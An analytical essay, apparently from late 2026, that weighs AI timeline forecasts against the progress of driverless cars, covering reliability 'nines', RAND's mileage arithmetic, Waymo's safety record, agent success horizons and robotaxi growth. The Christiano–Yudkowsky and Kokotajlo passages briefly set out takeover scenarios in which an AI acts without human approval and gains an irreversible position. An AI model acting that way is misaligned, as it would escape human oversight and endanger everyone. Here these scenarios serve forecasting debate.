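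The example is a poor match for Kokotajlo's route, because someone who studies AI algorithms works at a computer, can often measure the result within hours or days, and doesn't handle toxic samples. The list of tasks counts against the idea that AI will automate science in general before other work, but the need for computing power is the better objection to automated AI research.

Even if Erdil is right about research, driverless cars could still become common after general AI. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, or around 2045. Urmson's range for when driverless cars would be everywhere began in 2049. A forecaster could accept both estimates and conclude that general AI will come first, without an explosion in research.

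### World output and the car that nobody may sell

In September 2021, Christiano discussed takeoff with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. They disagreed about what the world will look like shortly before AI becomes that dangerous, and at one point used self-driving cars as a test case (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano predicts that world output, the total value of everything people produce, will complete a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing roughly 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. He reasons that a slightly worse version of a powerful system is usually possible a little earlier and is already worth a lot of money. Companies would sell the weaker versions, so growth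 would pick up before the strongest ones arrived.

Yudkowsky expected economic output to stay on its usual path until AI ended the world. He thought the need for approval holds back much of the economy more than a lack of inventions does. Designing a vaccine can take a day, but getting approval to sell it takes years. Similarly, a company whose AI was about to end the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car. But the AI could act without anyone's approval, so everyone would be dead before regulators approved the car for sale a few years later.

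Christiano replied that self-driving cars would very likely be widespread by then, so the only remaining question would be whether companies could update the cars already on the road. He also doubted that every country would block valuable technology. Yudkowsky answered that developed countries have made the same regulatory mistakes almost in unison, and gave their immigration limits as an example.

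| What one would see before the danger | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Growth speeds up over several years | Growth stays near its trend, then ends abruptly |
| Driverless cars | Already widespread | Possibly feasible but still waiting for approval |
| AI products | Gradual gains in many industries | Big gains mostly where regulation is light |
| The dangerous system | Close relatives already earn enormous sums | Perhaps a prototype with no comparable product before it |

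Yudkowsky meant his remark about cars as an illustration and didn't insist that general AI must come first. When Christiano asked about a world ten years on in which AI was important but not yet general, Yudkowsky said it might have self-driving cars, because ten years is long enough for many countries to approve them. On his view, whether driverless cars become common first depends heavily on how soon dangerous AI arrives.

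Events since then don't perfectly match either man's prediction. Several American cities have let Waymo sell driverless rides, so the need for approval has not kept the technology off the market. But Yudkowsky was talking about a car approved for sale, and the Tesla software available to private owners still needs supervision. Christiano's prediction that such cars would be widespread first has not come true yet, and it can't be proved wrong until AI becomes far more powerful than it is now.

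The test of world output has the same problem. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, the two forecasts "look the same until you are dead". Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually agreed on a bet about when AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it has little bearing on approval delays. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

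Kokotajlo described a case between the two in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Companies invent self-driving cars and useful robots several years before general AI, and everyone can see AI advancing and making money. But deployment is so slow that these machines barely affect world output before a general AI has gained a position that people can't reverse. Self-driving cars become common only after general AI arrives, despite being invented first. The takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test, even though the public had years of warning.

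### General models inside the car

These arguments all treat driving and general AI as separate projects. They were more separate when engineers built driving software from special-purpose parts joined by hand-written rules. Tesla replaced the last of these rules for motorway driving with a single trained network only in late September 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Since then, parts of the technology behind general AI have been moving into cars.

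In version 15 of Tesla's driving software, for example, the network that interprets camera images learned partly from millions of internet videos, and Tesla uses the same network in its humanoid robot. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), this improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. Tesla published no starting figure, so outsiders can't tell how often a driver still has to step in.

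*EMMA* (2024) describes how Waymo trained Gemini, Google's general model for text and images, to turn camera images into a planned path written as text. On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, its paths matched those of the human drivers more closely than earlier systems' paths did. This is a limited test, because the model's decisions don't affect what happens next in a recording. The model could also handle only a few images at a time, did not use laser or radar sensors, and needed a lot of computing power, each of which is a serious problem in a taxi.

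Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that reasons in words about why it should slow down or steer, then plans the path. On difficult cases, it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only a path. Performance rose steadily as the model grew from half a billion to seven billion parameters, which supports Kokotajlo's view that size matters. The model also ran in a test car with a delay of about a tenth of a second, so a model of useful size can react in time.

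Other general methods help before a car drives on the road. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next in a scene, and developers can use one to create practice drives. Wayve trained its *GAIA-1* (2023) on 4,700 hours of driving in London, and found that prediction errors fell as the model grew, at a rate that could be predicted from much smaller models. In 2026 Waymo introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a world model that Google DeepMind had built for general use. Such a simulator can create accidents and extreme weather that a fleet would rarely meet, which reduces the need to learn from harmful mistakes on real roads, provided that the simulated scenes behave like real ones.

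Engineers can also use a large model to train a small one. They run the large model in a data centre, record its outputs for millions of driving scenes, and train the car's network to reproduce them. This weakens Kokotajlo's argument about hardware, because a bigger data centre can then improve the car's driving somewhat, even though the car runs only the small network. It doesn't remove the hardware limit entirely, because a small network can store only part of what the large one has learned.

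If general models become necessary for good driving, a model with broad but incomplete abilities will probably come first, and better driverless cars will follow from it. A system that can do every remote job may arrive before or after those cars are common. Progress in the two fields would also be more closely linked than it was in 2019, when Brooks used Urmson's estimate to argue that general AI was decades away. A breakthrough in general AI would then let cars drive themselves sooner, but companies would still have to do the slower work of proving that the cars are safe and putting enough of them on the road.

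## Why reliability takes so long, in driving and in other work

Cars have been able to drive themselves well for short stretches since the 1980s. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described this history to Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In 1986 Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads. Around 2014 a friend at Waymo took Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto, and the car drove so well that he thought the product was close. More than a decade later he still would not call self-driving finished, because by "finished" he means that self-driving cars are so common that people no longer need a driving licence.

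### The march of nines

Karpathy explains the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. One nine is enough for a demonstration. Each further nine means removing nine tenths of the remaining failures, which in his experience takes about the same amount of work each time. He thinks his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years.

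This is a rule of thumb from someone who wasn't sure whether he had seen two nines or three. But it makes sense that later nines don't get easier with experience, because engineers have to see a failure before they can fix it. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers about 22 million miles a year. It would meet a problem that occurs once in 10,000 miles about six times a day, and a problem that occurs once in 100 million miles about once in four and a half years. Each nine makes the remaining failures ten times as rare, so engineers need ten times as much driving, real or simulated, to find the same number of them. The work per nine can stay constant only if fleets and simulators keep growing.

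Solving the main problem also tends to uncover smaller ones. A reader of Paul Christiano's (2023) essay on his lost robotaxi bets described how engineers overcome what everyone agrees is the one obstacle to using a technology, then discover many lesser problems that they must also solve before anyone can use the product.

### How many miles count as proof

A company must also show that its cars are reliable, which can take longer than making them so. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove themselves as safe as people. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a car is exactly that dangerous, the chance that it drives one mile without a death is

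R = 1 − 0.0000000109

and the chance that it drives n miles without a death is R^n. A clean record is convincing if such a dangerous car would rarely produce one. At 95% confidence, "rarely" means 5% of the time, so

R^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The fleet of 100 cars would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Less serious events are more common and so take much less driving to test:

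| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without such an event | Clean miles needed for proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 99.9999989% | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 99.999923% | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 99.99981% | 1.6 million |

By this measure, human drivers have almost eight nines of reliability per mile at avoiding deaths. Under the same formula, one 30-mile ride without a failure shows, at 95% confidence, only that the car fails in fewer than one mile in ten, which is Karpathy's first nine.

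The 275 million miles are a minimum that applies only if there are no deaths, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Cars that are safer than human drivers can also fail the test. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car with a tenth of the human rate would still fail about one time in four.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that RAND asked for 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers. It objects that such models rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection does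 not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which was calculated without the bell curve.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes nothing changes during the test. Companies keep revising their software and moving into new cities, and a strict tester would restart the count each time. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers, one researcher agrees that the assumption is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful for exposing claims based on far too little evidence. The researcher also thinks RAND's approach ignores too much, because nobody would build such a car without good grounds for confidence before it reached the road, so test miles only need to add to that confidence.

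Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not use test driving to prove that self-driving cars had an acceptably low fatality rate before selling them. Most of the evidence would have to come from cars already carrying passengers, and Waymo now has a good deal of that evidence.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, close to RAND's figure. It gives no separate comparison for deaths, though, and says it has not driven far enough to make one. For other outcomes it compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas:

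| Crashes involving | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |

The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

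Waymo's safety results depend heavily on how it builds the benchmark for human drivers. It starts with police reports from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves, because the human mileage includes both cars when two people collide. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raises the human injury rate to match. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74% instead of 82%.

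The methods for comparing Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers come from peer-reviewed studies. The latest is by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and finds significantly fewer crashes than with human drivers at all three levels of severity. Crashes with suspected serious injuries were 85% less frequent, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo also reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. Waymo's cars did not have significantly more crashes than human drivers in any of the eleven crash types. All the study's authors worked for Waymo, but the crash reports are public and other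 researchers can repeat the analysis.

Waymo's cars improve least on human drivers in rear-end collisions. Up to June 2026 they were in 88 rear-end collisions that caused an injury, compared with 169 expected of human drivers. Those 88 made up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts a crash no matter who caused it. According to Streetsblog USA (2026), its cars run into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than people do, so another driver probably hit the Waymo in many of the 88. Better driving by Waymo could prevent only some of these crashes, such as those where its car braked unexpectedly.

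The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that Waymo lists among its partners. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, so the researchers judged case by case whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They judged that 22% of the 736 crashes were serious enough to report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

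The 68% may be too low, because many people don't report crashes they should. But the results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and only 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, though the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two figures cover different kinds of crash, and Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the busy districts where its cars drive and people crash more. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may explain the weak San Francisco result. Both comparisons favour Waymo's cars there, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

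Streetsblog USA also argues that human driving is far too low a standard, because the human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If we subtract those shares from the human rate of serious crashes, Waymo's rate is still almost 90% lower than what remains. This check is rough because the shares come from fatal crashes nationwide, but it suggests that Waymo's cars would also have a lower rate of serious crashes than sober, attentive drivers.

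Another possibility is that Waymo benefits from newer cars. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues tested this using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo.

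The record covers a limited kind of driving. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and Waymo's main cities get little snow. The comparison measures how much harm the cars do, not whether they can finish every journey alone. A car in an unfamiliar situation can often stop and get help from a remote assistant, and if nobody hits it, the episode does not count against it. Waymo says this help is part of why it has been able to expand safely.

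The record also doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are. IIHS could not calculate their crash rates because they don't publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) can cover every company that files federal reports because it compares only the mix of crash types, such as the share that happen at intersections. That comparison doesn't require mileage data, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

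### Nines for programs that do office work

A program that works at a computer also needs more nines as its tasks get longer, because it has more chances to go wrong. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple model of this in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that a program has the same chance of ruining the task in every minute of work. If H is its 50% horizon, its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

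Success = 0.5^(t/H)

For any other success rate p, the horizon is

H × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

At 80% this gives 0.32 of H, and at 99% it gives 0.0145 of H. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 makes a good test. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, first estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the model predicts:

| Success rate required | Share of the 50% horizon | Predicted horizon |
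|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 0.32 | 93 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 25 seconds |

Each nine of reliability after the second, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon (the length of task a system can complete at that reliability) ten times shorter. To add a nine while keeping tasks the same length, a developer has to make the 50% horizon ten times as long. If that horizon doubled every four months, adding a nine would take about 13 months, compared with about two years at Tesla.

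But METR measured an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, not the predicted 93. The model predicts 94% success on 27-minute tasks, so Opus 4.5 failed at them about three times as often as predicted. It also did better on long tasks than the model would predict from the 27-minute figure alone, which implies a 50% horizon of only about 84 minutes.

So the length of a task is only part of what makes it hard for the program. Both measurements would fit, for example, if Opus 4.5 could never do 16% of tasks, however short, and had a constant failure rate on the rest, with a 50% horizon of about six and a half hours on those remaining tasks. Two measurements are not enough to prove this explanation, and faulty tasks in METR's test could have a similar effect. But if it were true, there would be no 99% horizon, because the program would fail 16% of even the shortest tasks. METR summarises its results with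 a smooth curve that has no such limit on the success rate. Extended to 99%, the curve gives a horizon of about seven seconds, instead of the four minutes in the table. Neither figure is reliable so far from the data, but both are reasons not to assume that a program with a long 50% horizon can be trusted with short tasks.

How to fix failures depends on their cause. If a program fails 20% of the time by chance, and someone can recognise a good result, three attempts at each task reduce the failures to under 1%. If the program can't do 16% of the tasks, at least 16% will still fail however many attempts it makes. Its developers must find out what it lacks and teach it, as engineers at a car company do with rare situations on the road.

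One model's results can't refute Ord's rule, especially as METR's estimates have wide margins of error. Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, and newer models have much longer 50% horizons. But a forecaster who assumes that a model's 80% horizon is a third of its 50% horizon may be far too optimistic.

RAND's formula also gives the number of tasks a program must complete without error to demonstrate its reliability. Showing a 99% success rate with 95% confidence takes 299 tasks, and showing 99.9% takes almost 3,000. If each task takes a person eight hours, the first test equals a little over a year of one person's work and the second about twelve years. Both tests are large but far smaller than the one for a car, where 275 million miles at 25 miles per hour take 11 million hours. A laboratory can also run thousands of copies of a program at once, without putting anyone on a road at risk.

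### Whether other jobs need so many nines

Christiano doubts that reliability will hold back most uses of AI as it held back self-driving cars. He points out that driving is known for requiring vigilance even when people do it. Most of the work is easy, but the driver must avoid mistakes in the rare difficult moments. Drivers make a long series of quick decisions that they cannot check first, whereas software engineers can think about their code and test it before anyone uses it. He suggests that exceptional moments in software engineering matter more as chances to do something valuable than as risks of disaster.

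Checking can make a system more reliable than the AI it uses. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in one of every ten changes to a piece of software, and tests and reviewers catch 99% of the mistakes. Only one change in a thousand then reaches users with a mistake in it. The checks have added two nines, raising reliability from 90% to 99.9%, without any improvement in the AI. Driving leaves less room for such checks, because a mistake like turning into the path of a lorry can cause a crash before anyone can catch it.

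Checking can also make an AI useful at a success rate that would make a taxi useless. Say a task takes a person an hour, an AI gets it right 80% of the time, and reviewing its work takes ten minutes. If the person redoes the failures, the average task takes 22 minutes of human time (10 plus a fifth of 60), a saving of nearly two thirds. If the review takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 62 and the AI saves no time. The saving depends on how much quicker it is to check the work than to do it.

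Karpathy agrees that much software can tolerate mistakes, such as programs made by "vibe coding", in which people describe a program to an AI and accept the code without reading it closely. But he thinks code for important systems needs the same care as driving. A mistake can open a security hole and expose the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He calls the damage from bad software "almost unbounded", whereas a car crash harms the people at the scene.

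Speed makes the reliability problem worse because mistakes happen more often. Patel suggested comparing a coding program with a person who makes a serious mistake about once in seven years. If the program worked a hundred times as fast and made serious mistakes at the same rate per piece of work, it would make one about every 26 days.

Karpathy's example also shows where Christiano's argument is weakest. Tests find the mistakes programmers thought of, and a security hole usually causes no trouble until an attacker uses it. If the checks in the earlier example caught only half of such flaws, they would add much less than one nine. Although a company can withdraw a faulty update within minutes, it cannot recall stolen data.

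Christiano is probably right about most of the hours that people spend at computers. Someone else usually reviews drafts, analyses and ordinary code before they can do harm, and the people who wrote them can correct them afterwards. Karpathy is right about a smaller part of the work, in which mistakes are hard to see and impossible to undo. The same job can include both kinds of work. An engineer may spend the morning on an unimportant web page and the afternoon on the system that stores customers' passwords.

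Patel suggested that driving may also differ from other work because car companies spent much of their time teaching machines to recognise their surroundings and respond sensibly to unfamiliar scenes. General models now come with much of this ability, so introducing one to a new job might resemble bringing a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because the models still make many mistakes and have many gaps. Opus 4.5's results give him some support, since it failed at short tasks more often than its success on long ones would suggest. But he accepted that software is "a million times easier" to change than anything physical, so companies should be able to repair and replace office programs much faster than cars.

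Christiano accepts that there is a big gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough", and that scores on academic tests make it look smaller than it is. He underestimated the gap himself when he bet on robotaxis, and he expects to see it throughout machine learning. The reader who described the hidden smaller problems concluded that AI will serve as an assistant, under human supervision, long before it can replace a worker. A drop-in remote worker has to do even the riskiest tasks, which an assistant can leave to a person, so it must be more reliable than an assistant that already saves its user most of the day.

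## How far driverless cars and trucks have spread

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, and its count of paid rides shows best how fast the business is growing. In May 2024 it gave 50,000 paid rides a week. Fortune (2024) reported more than 100,000 that October, and Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) put the figure above 400,000 in February 2026. Waymo reached half a million in March. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors that rides had doubled in less than a year (Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*). Sacra, a firm that estimates the finances of private companies, fills in some of the gaps:

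| Date | Waymo's paid rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| October 2024 | over 100,000 |
| Early 2025 | about 200,000 |
| December 2025 | 450,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| September 2026 | about 500,000 |
| November 2026 | over 500,000 |

Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold from May 2024 to March 2026 and then seem to have stopped growing. The later figures are round minimums, though, so rides may still have grown, and the November figure may only repeat the spring announcement. Alphabet gave no new count in July, when Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, mentioned only a new vehicle. Waymo had hoped to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026. It will almost certainly miss that target, because it was still reporting about half a million in the autumn, and doubling that would take more than six months even at its average pace before March.

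### What the California figures add

Waymo has to file detailed figures with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services in the state. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports a record 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Weekly rides had reached about 330,000 in April, then fell to 315,000 in June and averaged 288,000 in July and August. The dip coincided with a pause in freeway driving that lasted more than two months.

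September's figure was 50% higher than a year earlier but only 8% higher than in April. These comparisons imply very different growth rates, which matters for the projection below.

Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, gives a breakdown for the start of September that he credits to Bloomberg:

| Area | Cars | Square miles served |
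|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 |
| Seven other cities | about 400 in all | about 380 in all |

The total is at least 3,800 cars, and two thirds of them are in the first three areas, so the number of cities is a poor measure of the service's size. Tampa and Denver, for example, each had only a few dozen cars.

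California had about 56% of Waymo's cars. If Waymo gave 500,000 rides a week nationally, California accounted for 71% of them, and each car there averaged about 24 rides a day, twice as many as a car elsewhere. That is possible, since new services take time to attract customers. If cars were equally busy everywhere, the national total would be about 630,000 rides a week. The true total is probably between 500,000 and 630,000, so Waymo may have grown a little since March without announcing it.

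In late October, Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles to its robotaxi coverage in five areas, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). That brings the total to around 1,850 square miles, or about 0.06% of the land area of the 48 contiguous states. The share of Americans who live there is much higher because Waymo chose large cities.

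### China and Tesla

Chinese companies are Waymo's closest rivals in size. Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week on its Apollo Go service at the end of October 2025, about the level Waymo had reached that spring. Pony.ai had nearly 1,000 robotaxis in November 2025 and planned more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. WeRide started selling rides with no staff aboard in Abu Dhabi in November 2025, through Uber's app. These figures are a year old, and the fleets have probably grown since.

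Tesla is harder to classify because it has used the name Robotaxi for several kinds of ride. When it opened its service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat to watch the car. In the San Francisco area, an employee sat at the wheel. Tesla began giving some rides in Austin with no employee aboard in January 2026. Only rides with no employee aboard count towards Kokotajlo's million a day.

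Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, called Tesla's service a facade and predicted that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would matter in the United States. He wrote this three weeks before Tesla's first Austin rides without an employee on board, so part of his case is out of date. By Lambert's comparison, Tesla's service area in Houston alone was about 250 square miles by October 2026, larger than Waymo's in most cities. But a company can run very few cars in a large area, so Tesla's service area would be good evidence of progress only alongside a count of rides without an employee on board.

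### Trucks

Aurora, the company Urmson runs, started hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a human driver in the spring of 2025. Within weeks Paccar, which made the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat, and Aurora agreed. It said this person only observed and the software still did all the driving. By January 2026 Aurora had counted 250,000 driverless miles and added longer routes, including one from Fort Worth to El Paso. It planned to introduce a different truck in 2026 that could run with an empty cab, and to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year.

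A truck with an observer on board can still be driverless under SAE International's levels, but it saves the haulage company little labour as long as somebody has to ride in it.

Kodiak, another American company, has run trucks with nobody in the cab since around the start of 2025. They carry sand to oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, mostly on private roads with little traffic. The service is commercial, but it operates in very easy conditions, so it is weak evidence of how soon trucks will drive themselves across the country.

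Driverless lorries on motorways avoid the pedestrians and crossroads that city taxis face, and a company can start with a single route, but stopping safely is harder. A loaded lorry needs over 500 feet to stop from 65 miles per hour, much more than a car, so its sensors have to detect hazards from further away. When the software can't interpret a situation, a taxi can usually stop at the side of a city street without much danger, but a lorry that stops in a motorway lane creates a serious hazard.

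### Opening a new city

Waymo begins in a new city by mapping the streets and testing its cars with specialist drivers at the wheel. The cars then usually drive without a specialist, first for employees and later for the public. Each stage can reveal problems with local features, such as unusual junctions or signs, that engineers have to fix before the next stage. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes plans for mapping and testing with specialist drivers in the company's first German city.

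In February 2026 Waymo said it would use its new funding to enter more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo was in five cities at the start of the year, 11 by late April and 15 by the end of October, all of them American. With two months left, it had opened about half the planned number, but this was still much faster than before, as its first five cities had taken several years.

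A company also needs permission to start service in a city, but it can get permission for an area well before it offers service there. After California approved a large expansion in August, Waymo's filings covered 6,298 census tracts (small districts used for counting the population), up from 1,796. Hubbard notes that these are the tracts where Waymo is allowed to operate, and that the published data don't show where its cars picked people up.

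Weather limits which cities Waymo can choose, because snow hides lane markings, blocks sensors and lengthens stopping distances. Denver, where service opened in September 2026, is the first city on the list with regular heavy snow. The few dozen cars there will be a useful test this winter, but if Waymo has to suspend service during storms, residents will still need other transport.

### Building enough cars

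Waymo had about 3,000 cars in February 2026 and about 4,000 in early November, a gain of about 110 a month. A million rides a day would require 52,500 cars, or about 42,000 if every car were as busy as those in California. At 110 a month, Waymo would need more than 28 years to reach even 42,000, so it must add cars many times faster. The company estimates that its Arizona plant, which fits computers and sensors to finished vehicles, could eventually handle tens of thousands of cars a year.

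Most of Waymo's present fleet are electric Jaguars, a model that Jaguar has stopped making. One replacement is a Hyundai built in Georgia. The other, the Ojai, is a van-like vehicle from the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr and opened to public riders in 2026. In 2024 the United States raised its tariff on Chinese-made electric cars to 100%, which doubles the price of importing the bare vehicle but not the cost of the finished taxi, because Waymo adds the expensive driving equipment in Arizona. The tariff still favours the Hyundai and gives companies that operate in China a large cost advantage over Waymo.

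Waymo's rides in California fell by 3% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, probably not because it had too few cars. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles there in the third quarter, 18% more than in the second, and carried no passenger for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests three possible reasons: the fleet grew faster than demand, cars were preparing for new areas, and the freeway pause left cars in the wrong places. All three are consistent with Waymo having enough cars to meet demand. More cars would have helped little until demand rose or the freeway pause ended.

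### People behind the cars

Waymo has reported about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Few companies have disclosed such a ratio. Pony.ai said in 2025 that it aimed for one remote assistant per 30 cars by the end of that year.

The seven companies questioned by Senator Markey would not say how often their cars need help, but California data partly show this for Waymo. Its remote staff helped stopped cars there 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides and once every 205 miles. At Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, workers reportedly stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Waymo's count covers only stops and may leave out requests a car sends while moving. But the gap is so large that Waymo's cars very probably need far less help than Cruise's did.

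The rate of calls for help per mile was the same in both quarters, so the extra empty driving in the third quarter brought extra calls. If that rate and the staffing ratio stayed the same, 52,500 cars would need about 1,200 agents on duty at any time. Filling those posts around the clock with people who work 40 hours a week would take about 5,000 employees. A large company could hire that many, so the average workload is unlikely to stop Waymo from growing.

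Sudden peaks in requests for help are a bigger problem. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. If a quarter of those crossings had led to a request, the total would roughly equal the number of times Waymo's staff now help stopped cars in all of California on an average day.

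Brooks concluded that Waymo did not have enough people on duty. Waymo's account of a backlog and slow responses supports him, though it omits the number of people working. Hiring enough staff for such rare events would leave most of them idle on ordinary days, so Waymo instead changed the software to let cars cross junctions with less help when the traffic lights are out. That should work for power cuts, but the next event that leaves every car needing help at once may have a different cause.

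Some cars also need help in person. Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open, and tow-truck drivers collect cars with worse problems. The ratio of remote staff to cars doesn't count either group.

### What a ride costs

Alphabet reports Waymo's costs only as part of a division called Other Bets, which had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The division includes other businesses, so Waymo's share of the loss is unknown. If it were half, Waymo would have lost about $160 on each of roughly 6.5 million rides. Most of that loss would probably come from spending on research and new cities, which a bigger service could spread over more rides.

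Sacra's estimates of Waymo's annual revenue work out to between $12 and $17 a ride. In California, each ride in the third quarter involved about 8.2 miles of driving, including miles without a passenger, so Waymo earned roughly $1.50 to $2.10 for every mile its cars drove. To make a profit, it would have to spend less than that per mile on the car, electricity, cleaning, repairs, insurance and remote staff.

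Empty driving makes this harder. If a car costs $1 a mile to run and is empty for a share e of its miles, then

Cost per passenger mile = $1 / (1 − e)

The cost rose 13%, from $1.70 at the second quarter's share of empty miles to $1.92 at the third quarter's, even though the cars themselves had not become more expensive. Human taxi drivers also drive many miles without a fare, so Waymo does not need to eliminate empty miles to compete with them.

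Pony.ai says that its newest cars in Guangzhou already cover their running costs, at an average of 23 rides a day. If so, cheap driverless cars can cover their running costs when they are used about as much as Waymo's cars are in California. The claim applies to only one city and excludes the cost of developing the technology.

Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026 and borrowed $5 billion, its first loan, in October. The $21 billion would cover the whole division's losses for about two and a half years at the third quarter's rate.

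### When a million rides a day might arrive

A million rides a day is seven million a week, 14 times Waymo's half a million. If rides kept growing tenfold every 22 months, as they did between May 2024 and March 2026, Waymo would get there in

22 × log₁₀(14) ≈ 25 months

Counting from March 2026 puts the date at April 2028. But Waymo was still reporting about half a million rides in September, so ridership grew little in those six months. Counting from September moves the date to October 2028, assuming growth immediately returns to its earlier pace.

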